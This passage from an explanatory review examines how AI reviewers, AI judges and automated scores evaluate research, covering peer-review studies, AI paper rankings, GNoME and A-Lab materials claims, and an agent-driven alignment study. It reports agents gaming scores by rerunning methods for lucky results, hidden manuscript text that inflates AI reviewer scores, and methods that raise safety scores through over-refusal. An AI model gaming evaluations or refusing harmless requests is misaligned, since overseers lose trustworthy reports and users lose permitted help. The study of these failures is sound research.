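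If all 41 were negative, a program that rejected every paper unread would also have scored 41 out of 41, and Cohen's kappa could not be calculated because chance agreement would already be 100%. The result shows that the judge didn't approve work the scientists considered a failure, but not whether it would recognise a success, which a benchmark meant to measure progress will eventually require. The scientists did not review any of GPT-6 Astra's papers, which were the most likely to include a success.

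The other two rows are more informative because the judge and the scientists sometimes disagreed. When the judge disagreed with a criticism that the rubrics covered, it was more lenient than the scientist. On quality and impact, this happened for 20 of the 55 covered criticisms, and no rubric item addressed another 18 criticisms. Together, the rubrics and the judge reproduced fewer than half of the scientists' criticisms on this question.

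Because the study started from the scientists' criticisms, it also could not detect false alarms, where the judge failed an item and the scientist saw nothing wrong. None of the three questions was about integrity either. The scientists therefore provided no direct support for the finding that most submissions failed the integrity check. The best independent evidence for it is the hand-labelled sample in *Beyond fabrication*.

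Lee and colleagues say that their rubrics check necessary conditions and that experts are still needed to judge scientific merit. Some criticisms that the rubrics missed would be hard to turn into checklist items. For example, one scientist complained that the papers did not tell a story or guide the reader through the findings.

In another criticism, the scientist said that a submission on the metals problem summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. The rubric had one item on whether the literature supported the method's motivation and another on how deeply the submission engaged with earlier research. The judge passed both with high confidence because the submission compared its method with several existing ones. The scientist accepted that it made these comparisons, but the comparisons did not explain why the method took the form it did. Lee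 and colleagues suggest turning criticisms like these into new rubric items, but here the judge missed the problem even though two items already covered the subject.

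## AI reviewers compared with human reviewers

The studies described so far judged AI reviewers by how well they agreed with people. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) instead had 45 scientists rate criticisms from human and AI reviews of the same papers. The comparison matters in practice because AI review is already in use. AAAI-26, a large AI conference, ran an AI reviewer on all 22,977 main-track submissions.

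### Judging criticisms instead of verdicts

Most earlier studies tested whether an AI reviewer's scores or accept/reject recommendations matched those of people. Kim and colleagues reject this measure, partly because human verdicts are inconsistent. A second NeurIPS committee would have turned down about half of the papers that the first one accepted. The measure also ignores the criticisms behind the verdicts. Two reviewers may both recommend rejection, one because of a real flaw in the statistics and the other because they misread a figure.

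The team therefore split the reviews of 82 papers into 2,960 criticisms, each about one aspect of a paper. The papers came from the physical, biological and health sciences, and 73 of them had appeared in *Nature Communications*. For each paper, the journal had published the original referees' reports, and the authors had posted the pre-review manuscript.

Three AI agents, running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, reviewed these manuscripts. They could open the supplementary files, run the submitted code and search the web, but the team blocked publishers' sites so the agents could not look up the final versions or their reviews. Each agent could make at most five criticisms and had to support them with quotations from the paper, its code or other sources.

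The scientists, who worked in the papers' subfields, spent 469 hours on the ratings. They first marked each criticism as correct or incorrect, then rated the correct ones as significant, marginally significant or not significant. If a criticism was at least marginally significant, they also judged whether the evidence for it was sufficient. A criticism was "fully positive" if it was correct, significant and well supported. Each scientist also chose the best and worst human review of the paper.

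| Reviewer | Correct | Significance of correct criticisms (0–2) | Sufficient evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored significantly higher than the best human (p = 0.009). The other two AI reviewers did not differ significantly from the best human, and all three scored higher than the worst.

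### How much the 60% means

The combined measure is a percentage, so it doesn't reflect the number of criticisms in a review. AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms, compared with 8.8 for human reviews. The scientists gave a fully positive rating to 544 criticisms by top-rated human reviewers and 259 by GPT-5.2 (some criticisms count twice because 27 papers had two raters). An author would therefore have received about twice as many useful comments from the best human reviewer as from GPT-5.2.

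The limit of five criticisms probably makes it easier for the AI reviewers to score well on a percentage, though Kim and colleagues describe it as a stricter bar. The AI reviewers were told to report only major problems, while human referees also list typos and small requests, which count as marginal at best on the scale. Among correct criticisms, 47% of the top-rated humans' were rated below "significant", compared with 32% of GPT-5.2's. It would be fairer to compare each person's five most important points with the AI's five.

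When the scientists compared whole reviews, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. This is a strong result for the AI, since the best human was the top one of up to three referees.

The ratings were not blinded, because the survey labelled the AI reviewers, and their fixed format would have identified them anyway. This matters most for significance, where the AI reviewers had their advantage and the scientists agreed least. Two scientists rating the same criticism chose the same level of significance 59.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.31. If a polished format makes a criticism seem more important, some of the advantage may come from presentation.

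All 82 papers were eventually published, so the study can't show whether AI reviewers would catch the flaws that should keep a paper out of a journal. The models may also have seen some of the published papers or reviews in training, and blocking web searches would not prevent that.

### What AI reviewers get wrong

The scientists could add written comments, and Kim and colleagues sorted 260 complaints about the AI reviewers into 16 recurring weaknesses. The five most common weaknesses account for 189 of the complaints.

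| Weakness | Comments |
|---|---|
| Ignores what is normal in the field | 54 |
| Makes excessive or out-of-scope demands | 46 |
| Says something is missing when the paper includes it | 37 |
| Repeats the other AI reviewers | 28 |
| Is vague or wordy, with no clear request | 24 |

GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for leaving out details that an outsider would need to reproduce the analysis. The scientist agreed the details were missing but called the comment irrelevant, because groups at CERN keep this material internally and journals don't expect them to share it. A reviewer who knew only the general rules of good practice could easily make the same mistake.

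In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a paper on air pollution in China for not correcting for a known bias in climate models, but the manuscript described the correction, with an equation, in lines 489–496. Kim and colleagues attribute the error to the way the agents handle long documents. An agent that fills its context window summarises what it has read and can lose details it needs later.

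The quotations seemed to make AI criticisms easier to judge. Pairs of scientists agreed on whether the evidence was sufficient for 94.3% of AI criticisms, compared with 83.9% of human ones. But the complaint about air pollution also came with a genuine quotation, and quoting one passage cannot show that the rest of a paper leaves something out.

The scientists also praised the AI reviewers, most often for checking statistics and methods (45 comments) and for reading the submitted code (28). For one paper on simulating electrons, GPT-5.2 compared the equations with the code and found that readers could not tell which version of the method the authors had run. The scientist was impressed and said they didn't regularly check code because it takes too long. Many of the problems in AI-written papers show up only in the code, so AI reviewers may be most useful for checking it.

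### An AI rater for the AI reviewers

Kim and colleagues also built PeerReview Bench, a benchmark in which an AI rater replaces the scientists. Claude Opus 4.7, tested as a rater, agreed with the scientists about as often as the scientists agreed with each other (87.9% on correctness, compared with 85.8% between scientists).

The benchmark still gives some models much higher scores than the scientists did. Its AI rater judged 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms fully positive, compared with 60.0% for the scientists. The figures are 75.5% and 53.1% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 53.4% and 50.2% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The benchmark used a slightly later version of the agent software and 78 of the 82 papers, but these changes seem too small to explain GPT-5.2's 29-point gap. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the AI rater is too lenient about significance. A rater can agree with people on most individual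 criticisms and still get the average wrong if most of its mistakes are in the same direction.

### Different reviewers, similar criticisms

To find out how often reviewers made the same point, the team had GPT-5.4 compare 65,704 pairs of criticisms. A pair counted as a match if both criticisms were about the same fault in the same part of the paper. GPT-5.4 was right on 92.7% of the 164 pairs that the team had labelled by hand. The team adjusted the results for its error rate.

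About 26% of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews (95% interval 16–35%). The scientists marked 82% of these as correct and 48% as fully positive, so roughly one AI criticism in eight was both useful and new. Each AI review had about four criticisms, so an editor who adds one AI reviewer to a human panel could expect one useful new criticism for every two papers.

The AI reviewers repeated each other much more than the human reviewers did. Among pairs of criticisms by two different AI reviewers, 20.9% matched, compared with 3.4% for two different people. This sixfold gap is less certain than it looks, because the figures before adjustment were 20.7% and 6.0%, and none of the hand-labelled pairs contained two human criticisms. Shorter lists also raise the match rate. If two reviewers share one criticism, one in 16 pairs matches when each makes four criticisms, but only one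 in 81 when each makes nine.

Comparing whole panels avoids the problem with pairs. On the 53 papers with three reviews of each kind, the three AI reviewers made 12.7 criticisms per paper, and 3.1 of them (24%) came from only one reviewer. The three human reviewers made 25.8 per paper, and 11.5 of them (45%) came from only one reviewer. The difference is still large, though smaller than sixfold.

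Authors seem to lose little when an AI reviewer replaces one of three human reviewers. The all-human and mixed panels each produced an average of 3.9 fully positive criticisms that no other panel member had made, and the mixed panel produced fewer weak criticisms. With three AI reviewers, the average fell to 1.8. This measure understates the all-AI panel's usefulness because it excludes any point that two reviewers share, even though the author benefits from hearing it once. But the three AI reviewers made criticisms matching only 46% of the human ones, so authors who received only AI reviews would miss much of what people had noticed.

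### Paid evaluations in economics and social science

Editors and funders may want scores for ranking papers, but Kim and colleagues did not test these. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared AI scores with those of paid experts at The Unjournal, which commissions and publishes evaluations of working papers in economics and social science. Its evaluators give each paper a percentile on each of seven criteria, relative to other serious recent research in the same area.

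GPT-5 Pro received each paper as a PDF, with the same guidelines, in a single prompt. It had to write an assessment of about 1,000 words before giving any scores. The table shows the rank correlations for the 45 papers with both kinds of evaluation. A correlation of 1 means that two judges ranked the papers in the same order, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated.

| Criterion | Two experts | GPT-5 Pro and the experts' average | GPT-5 Pro and one expert (estimate) | GPT-5 Pro's average score minus experts' |
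|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.44 | +6.4 |
| Claims and evidence | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.33 | +4.0 |
| Methods | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.45 | +4.5 |
| Advancing knowledge | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.36 | +7.9 |
| Logic and communication | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.22 | +9.6 |
| Open science | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.09 | −17.0 |
| Global relevance | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.33 | +6.1 |

The third column gives the model an advantage, because the average of several experts' scores (1.9 experts per paper here) is less noisy than one expert's score. Klotzbücher and colleagues correct for this in the overall rating, and the other estimates in the fourth column use the same correction. With this correction, GPT-5 Pro agrees with an expert about as well as another expert does. The sample is small, though, and the 95% interval for the two experts' overall agreement runs from 0.13 to 0.66.

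The result also depends on the type of correlation. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which accounts for the distances between scores, is 0.57 between two experts but 0.34 between GPT-5 Pro and the experts' average. This is probably because the model gives very good and very bad papers scores closer to the middle of the scale, and such papers have a large effect on a Pearson correlation.

Klotzbücher and colleagues treat the experts' disagreement as a ceiling on how well a model can do. Disagreement does limit how closely a model can agree with the experts, but that limit is higher than the correlation between two experts. If each expert's score is a shared judgment plus independent random noise, and two experts correlate at 0.43, then a judge with no noise would correlate with either of them at √0.43, or about 0.66. GPT-5 Pro's 0.44 is well below that.

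This also explains how a model can agree with experts more than they agree with each other, as GPT-5 Pro did on advancing knowledge. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) similarly reports that an AI judge comparing AI-written research reports agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. This can happen when the judge is more consistent than the experts, even if its judgment is no better. On open science, the experts' scores showed no agreement with each other, so even a perfect judge could not have agreed with them.

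*How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?* (Ganum and Atashbar, 2026) also found that GPT models gave higher and less varied ratings than experts did. *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation* (2026) reports that models were good at separating expert-recommended articles from the rest, but struggled to distinguish several levels of quality. An editor may be able to use such scores to screen out weak papers, but choosing the best of the good ones requires finer distinctions.

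A model can give papers scores similar to those of experts but identify different problems. Klotzbücher and colleagues compared the main issues GPT-5.2 Pro listed for 14 papers with the experts' critiques. The model found nearly all of the experts' concerns on some papers but missed important ones on others. The comparison relied on GPT-5.2 Pro to determine what counted as a match. An earlier version of their paper cites work by Zhang and Abernethy in which even the strongest reasoning models found only a small fraction of confirmed critical errors.

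### What happens when a score selects the winner

If people use a score to pick the best papers, they will tend to pick ones whose scores are too high. In a simple model, each paper has a true value, and its score is that value plus random error. If the values and errors are independent and normally distributed, then:

expected value − average value = r × (score − average score)

Here r is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences in the papers' value. Suppose a paper scores 2 points above average. If r is 0.5, it is expected to be 1 point better than average, and if r is 0.2, 0.4 points better. The rest of the 2 points is expected to be error.

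Searching a larger pool increases this overestimate. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 10 papers will score about 1.5 points above average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. With r at 0.5, their expected true values are about 0.8 and 1.6 points above average. The larger search still finds a better paper, but its score is too high by about twice as much.

In this model, r is also the correlation between two equally noisy judges whose errors are independent. The Unjournal's figure of 0.43 would therefore suggest an r of about 0.43 for one expert's overall score, provided that the experts agree because they recognize the paper's real value. If they agree because they share a prejudice, r is lower.

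### Why more AI reviewers may not help much

Averaging several reviews raises r because independent errors partly cancel out, but errors the reviewers share do not. The next table shows the effect of averaging reviews from reviewers who each have an r of 0.5, both when their errors are independent and when any two reviewers' errors correlate at 0.6, a value used only for illustration.

| Reviews averaged | r with independent errors | r with correlated errors |
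|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.63 |

If a paper's average score from three reviewers is 2 points above the mean, its expected advantage is 1.5 points when the reviewers' errors are independent and about 1.15 when they are correlated. Adding seven more reviewers with correlated errors barely changes the second figure. The scores of any two such reviewers would correlate at 0.8, so anyone who used their agreement to measure reliability (r) would put it at 0.8 when it was 0.5.

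The overlap that Kim and colleagues measured is a reason to suspect shared errors, but it does not prove them, because reviewers also overlap when they find the same real flaw. The team does not report how often the AI reviewers made the same incorrect criticism, which is needed to calculate the benefit of averaging.

There is more direct evidence that AI reviewers share a bias towards leniency. In *Agentic Workflows for Economic Research* (2025), economists rated the outputs of AI research workflows without seeing the scores from a panel of two models. Their average was 0.440, and the panel's was 0.645. Adding equally lenient reviewers won't close this gap.

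AI reviewers can also agree on a wrong ranking. Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) describes a tournament by Serafin Grundl in which three AI models compared empirical economics work by people and AI agents. All three produced the same ranking, with an agent running GPT-5.4 first and the human researchers last. Two of the reviewers, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also powered competing agents. The ranking may be right, but if all three models are biased toward the same style of code and writing, their agreement adds little evidence beyond a single model's ranking.

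### A list of the top 1%

In July 2026, the company QED Science published "The 1%", a list of the past year's best preprints according to its AI score for originality and validity. *Can AI Judge Study Quality?* (Spichak, 2026) describes the argument that followed. The company claimed that its score measured quality more accurately and with less bias than journal rank. To test this, it asked experts to judge 100 papers on which the score and journal rank disagreed. The experts reached a confident verdict on 70 papers and sided with the score on slightly more than 64% of those.

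With 70 papers, the 95% interval for that figure is roughly 53–74%, so the score seems to have some advantage in these disputed cases. But identifying the top 1% of papers is much harder than beating journal rank. If the simple model holds, only about a quarter of the papers with scores in the top 1% would also be in the top 1% by value if r is 0.5, and about a tenth if r is 0.2.

A. Sina Booeshaghi, a researcher at Berkeley, objected that the company had not shown that its score measures quality and had not released the code. He also ran the company's white paper through its tool, and it scored 46 out of 100. The researcher Ran Blekhman criticised the prominence of prestigious American institutions in the company's list. Oded Rechavi, a cofounder of the company, replied that these institutions have more money and more established researchers, so they are more likely to do good work. He may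 be right, but a score that rewards signs of prestige would produce a similar list.

Errors of this kind break the formula's assumption that error is random. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) raises the same doubt about AI scores in general, which may reflect quality or may reflect features that usually accompany it, such as a section on the study's limitations. Those features might be a reasonable guide to quality in ordinary papers, but once authors know that a score matters, they can add them without improving the research. Klotzbücher and colleagues warn that authors may start writing for the model. Some may cheat by hiding text in a manuscript, which can raise an AI reviewer's score.

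An AI agent that revises a paper until its score goes up can have the same effect without anyone intending it, and AI reviewers have accepted papers with no experiments behind them. The value of r for ordinary papers is then too high for papers revised this way. To find the correct value, experts would have to rate a sample of the revised papers without seeing the AI's scores.

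## New materials and alignment methods selected by automated scores

AI systems can also propose far more crystals and training methods than people could examine, so developers rely on automated scores to choose among them. In materials science, chemists later checked some of the results by hand and disputed most of them.

### GNoME's count of stable crystals

GNoME, a machine-learning system that Google DeepMind published in November 2023, proposes inorganic crystals and predicts whether they are stable. A crystal is stable in this sense if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. The lowest-energy compounds form a boundary called the convex hull, and GNoME found 2.2 million structures whose calculated energy was below the hull known at the time. Just under 400,000 of these remained stable when they were also compared with one another.

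The developers called this "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". The materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined the claim in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*.

| What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|
| The first 250 of 2,047 entries in an online archive | Many implausible or unoriginal structures, but no overall count |
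| 10 random entries from the list of 384,870 stable structures | All 10 corresponded to a known structure, usually a more symmetrical one |
| The elements in the full list | 41,667 entries (11%) contained one of six highly radioactive elements |
| The symmetry of the full list | The four commonest symmetry groups, about a third of entries, all lacked a centre of symmetry, which is rare in known crystals |

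Most of the faults had the same cause. GNoME's calculations assume a temperature of absolute zero and give each element its own positions in the crystal. In the proposed compound TbSmSeO₂, for example, terbium and samarium occupy separate sites. Their ions have the same charge and nearly the same size, so in a real crystal they would almost certainly mix at random, which would make the compound a variant of a known structure.

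Higher temperatures favour mixing. If two elements share a set of sites equally and at random, the free energy falls by k<sub>B</sub>T ln 2 per atom on those sites, where k<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C, this is about 0.076 electronvolts. An ordered crystal must be lower in energy than the mixed one by at least this much to be the stable form at that temperature, and a calculation at absolute zero omits this term.

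This also weakens one of the claims made for GNoME. In Axios' *An AI boost for developing new materials* (2023), Ekin Dogus Cubuk of DeepMind said the system could discover crystals with five or six elements after training on crystals with at most four. One of the ten random entries, Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁, has five elements. But hafnium, zirconium and niobium would probably share sites, and if they are counted as one element, the formula reduces to Zr₄Ir₂N, a known compound with three elements.

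Chemists also count a new composition within a known structure type as a new compound, so the ten matches are not ten failures. Cheetham and Seshadri considered the overall compositions credible and the approach sound. But they found no strikingly novel compounds, and they argued that a compound becomes a material only when it shows some use, which nobody had demonstrated for anything on the list.

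DeepMind does not seem to have replied to them directly. In conference slides from October 2024, Aykol (2024) still gave a figure of more than 400,000 new stable materials. He added that experimenters had already made 736 of the predicted crystals, and that another group had used GNoME's predictions to synthesise new chlorides. These successes show that some predictions are right, but not what share of them are, because nobody has tried to make most of the others.

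### A-Lab's count of syntheses

Researchers at Berkeley built A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, to make predicted compounds. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) describes how it works. Language models trained on the literature propose a recipe, robots carry it out, and another program analyses the product with X-rays. If the synthesis fails, the system proposes a better recipe. In 2023 the team reported that A-Lab had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days. The targets were compounds that the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals, labelled "theoretical".

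X-rays scattered by a powder produce peaks at angles that depend on how the atoms are arranged. A-Lab's software used Rietveld refinement, which calculates the peaks for a proposed structure and adjusts the structure until they match the measured ones. A good match doesn't prove that the structure is right, because different structures can have nearly identical patterns. Elements that occupy separate sites instead of mixing randomly may add extra peaks, but these can be too weak to see if the elements have similar numbers of electrons. A less symmetrical structure also has more adjustable parameters, so it can fit better without being correct.

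In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined all 43 products that the A-Lab team claimed, including two that had needed human help, and concluded that none was new. About two thirds were probably known compounds in which elements share crystal sites, although the predicted structures put those elements on separate sites. Other products had diffraction patterns that fitted known compounds, or mixtures of them, better than the target. A few products were correctly identified but had already been reported.

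Leeman and colleagues also objected that the software looked for evidence that the target was present but did not look for other explanations. A chemist who tries to combine three elements should first check whether leftover ingredients or known compounds of those elements explain the pattern.

The A-Lab team published a correction in 2026. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), the team upheld 36 of 40 reported successes and judged the other four inconclusive. The corrected success rate is 36 of 57 targets (63%), down from 71%. The team also explained that "new" meant new to its prediction platform, and that it had counted partly disordered versions of a target as successes.

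The developers count 36 successes and the critics count no new materials, largely because they use different definitions. An already known, disordered version of a target can be a success under the developers' definition but a failure under the critics'. They also disagree about some of the evidence, since Leeman and colleagues thought that most of the products had been wrongly identified.

### Testing predictions in the laboratory

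Neither dispute shows how often a predicted compound forms when someone tries to make it. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to synthesize 34 three-element compounds that the Materials Project or two similar databases list as stable or nearly so. They melted the elements together in an electric arc, then heated some samples for a week, and compared the samples' X-ray patterns with ordered and disordered structural models.

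| What formed | Compounds |
|---|---|
| A predicted stable structure | 6 |
| A different ordered structure with the same composition | 2 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another disordered mixture of the elements | 1 |
| Several other compounds | 11 |
| Something unidentified, but not the predicted structure | 4 |

Of the six compounds in the first row, three were new, two were already in the literature, and one was a close relative of a known compound. If only unreported compounds in a predicted ordered structure count as successes, the success rate was 3 out of 34, or 9% (95% interval 3–23%). One of the two compounds in the second row also had a previously unreported structure, though not the predicted one.

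The team detected disorder in Hf₂MoIr from the absence of a diffraction peak at 23.6°, which would have appeared if molybdenum and iridium had taken separate sites as predicted. A model that estimates the chance of disorder from the chemical formula alone had given 90% for this compound and 20% or less for the three new compounds, so using it as a filter could save a lot of wasted effort. It would have missed many of the targets that split into several compounds, and its estimates for some of those targets were near zero.

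Checking the literature was difficult even for specialists. Di Gianluca and colleagues discovered only after a more thorough search that three of the compounds they had made were already known. One of them, YSnCu, is in the standard catalogue of known crystal structures, but the Materials Project still labels it "theoretical", the label A-Lab had relied on to choose new targets.

Arc melting is only one way to make a compound, so some of the compounds that failed might be made by another route. The success rate also depends heavily on the chemistry. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite an earlier group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds within one well-understood chemical family, and another that made none of 15 sulphides and selenides. In a more recent test of database predictions, a group made 7 of 16 targets, but 6 of the 7 had reportedly been made before.

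The same problem affects MatterGen, a generative model from Microsoft that designs crystals. Its best-known laboratory success is TaCr₂O₆, but Di Gianluca and colleagues point out that chemists had already made a disordered form of it in 1971. By their standard, the MatterGen compound would be new only if tantalum and chromium occupied separate sites in the sample.

### Ten alignment failures and one score

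Alignment researchers try to make AI models behave as intended. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour. The study appears on Anthropic's blog under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would propose a method, use it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, receive a score, and share the result with the others. The agents were not allowed to use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. The last column of the table describes a further test that the agents never saw.

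| Failure | Behaviour that lowers the score | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | Repeated pushback over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | A new family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | An agent that uses tools |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for advantage | New text-based games |
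| Deception | Saying something it knows is false under pressure | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source doesn't support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | Scenes with two people |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or misusing personal information | Cases under the EU's data protection law |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | Games that set reward against ethics |
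| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Science questions |

The agents optimised three to five other benchmarks per failure. For each one, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, which penalises uneven progress. If a method closes 0.5, 0.5 and 0.08 of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.36 but the geometric mean is 0.27. If a method closes none of the gap on even one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

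A method also had to pass tests of general knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following, but it could pass despite a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. The methods reported for the ten failures all lowered the instruction-following score, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and still passed.

### Whether a higher score means a safer model

The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. For each failure, the team then took the leading method that did best on that benchmark and tested it with Petri, an auditing tool in which an AI model invents conversations to provoke the bad behaviour and grades the worst response. The chosen methods beat the untrained models on almost every failure. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

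These checks make it unlikely that the agents had only learned to pass particular tests. The checks are still fairly close to the original benchmarks, because the team chose held-out tests with the same underlying cause. For instance, a method that stops a model from lying under pressure might not help when a user instructs it to lie. Another Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, did the auditing and grading, so it may also miss some of the same problems as the agents.

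For two failures, the team audited methods from different parts of the ranking. Lower grades are safer.

| Method's position in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Higher scores were associated with safer behaviour up to the middle of the ranking, but made little or no difference above it. Some flattening is expected, because the best of about 150 noisy scores tends to be high partly by chance. Chen and colleagues also suggest that the benchmarks or the small models may have left little room for further improvement. With only four methods per failure, they can't distinguish between these explanations.

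The agents needed to optimise several benchmarks for their progress to carry over to others. When a team of agents optimised only one prompt-injection benchmark, its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%).

A model can also raise its safety score by refusing more requests. In a week-long experiment on a larger model, the agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harm at once. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6, while another scored 48.0 and was safer on nine of the ten. The team rejected the higher-scoring method because it also refused more harmless requests.

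The agents have had one trial on a frontier model. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and after about 60 hours the model reached 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version. However, the agent was optimising the Petri score, so this result lacks the independent test that the small models had.

There is therefore good evidence that the methods reduce these specific behaviours in the models tested, but little evidence about any others. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that alignment research by AI could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues limited this risk by choosing failures that existing benchmarks can measure, and say their results may not carry over to research that is harder to check.

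### The comparison with 28 researchers

Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea and had to follow the same rules as the agents. The team implemented each idea and scored it the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

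Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, so an idea with one bad setting could score zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which biases it upwards. The 6.4-hour figure also slightly understates the agents' work, since five agents worked in parallel, for a total of about 32 hours.

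A fairer test would give researchers the same number of attempts as the agents, or compare the researchers' ideas with the agents' first proposals. The study does support the narrower claim that agents with fast feedback can find better-scoring methods than experienced people can propose without feedback.

The team also started 30 runs from a human idea, and these did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. All the agents began by reading a survey of the human literature, so this result doesn't show that human ideas are useless.

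### What people learned from the methods

Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, its data and why it expected the method to work. The papers were meant to let people understand and verify the methods. Agents could not change their papers after seeing the score, which prevented the kind of after-the-fact explanation that Jr. AI Scientist added to its results.

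Language models did most of the checking of the 1,601 methods. One model compared each paper with its code, and others looked for cheating, which they found in 39 cases. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. People inspected the benchmarks, reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each, but the study does not seem to include expert ratings of the methods. It therefore can't show whether human reviewers would have caught problems that the automated checks missed.

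Reading the papers can still be informative. On deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method were both based on training the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a plain question. The agents added pairs of examples that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement, intended to keep the model from learning to contradict everything it was told.

The agent's explanation of why this should work is plausible, but a good score doesn't confirm it. The team learned more about causes by restricting what the agents could do. On sycophancy, agents limited to ordinary training on example answers closed 4.5% of the gap. Allowing one extra technique, which trains the model to match the outputs of a frozen copy of itself, raised this to 18.7%, and agents with no restrictions reached 26.4%. Each condition was run only once, so this is tentative evidence that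 the training technique mattered more than the data.

### What outside experts could check

Chemists could check the results from GNoME and A-Lab without access to either system. Cheetham and Seshadri needed only the list of predictions, a catalogue of known crystals, and their knowledge of which elements tend to mix. Leeman and colleagues reanalysed the X-ray patterns. Anyone with a suitable laboratory can also try to make a predicted compound, as Di Gianluca and colleagues did.

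Outside researchers can do something similar with most of the alignment study, since Chen and colleagues released their code and benchmarks and the small models are public. They could repeat a half-hour training run and then try to provoke the bad behaviour in new ways. They can't do this for the early version of Claude Opus 4.8, because only Anthropic has it.

Deciding when a check is complete is harder for an alignment method than for a new material. A chemist can compare a compound with a catalogue of about 200,000 known structures and take further measurements if the X-ray pattern is ambiguous. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways a model can misbehave, so an outside tester can show that a training method has failed but can't establish that the model is safe.

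## Whether explanations help people judge results

The agents in the alignment study had to explain each method before they saw its score, but the study did not measure whether the explanations helped anyone judge the methods. Other researchers have tested explanations more directly. One group used them to look for new antibiotics, another taught chess grandmasters ideas drawn from a program, and others measured whether people decide better with explanations than without them. Most of these studies date from 2020 to 2024 and used models much weaker than today's.

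### An antibiotic search that named the active fragment

In a study that *Nature* published online in December 2023, Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues looked for antibiotics using a model whose promising predictions came with explanations. They first measured how well 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin and blood infections, and how toxic the compounds were to human cells. They used these results to train graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds. The networks then predicted the activity and toxicity of 12,076,365 compounds.

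Besides scores, which the chemists could use to rank compounds, the team extracted a "rationale" for compounds with high predicted activity and low predicted toxicity. A rationale is a small part of the molecule that gets a high score from the model even without the rest of the molecule. To find one, the program starts with the whole molecule, removes some atoms and bonds from its edges, and scores what remains. There are too many ways to trim a molecule to try them all, so the program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly explores the sequences of cuts that have led to the highest scores so far.

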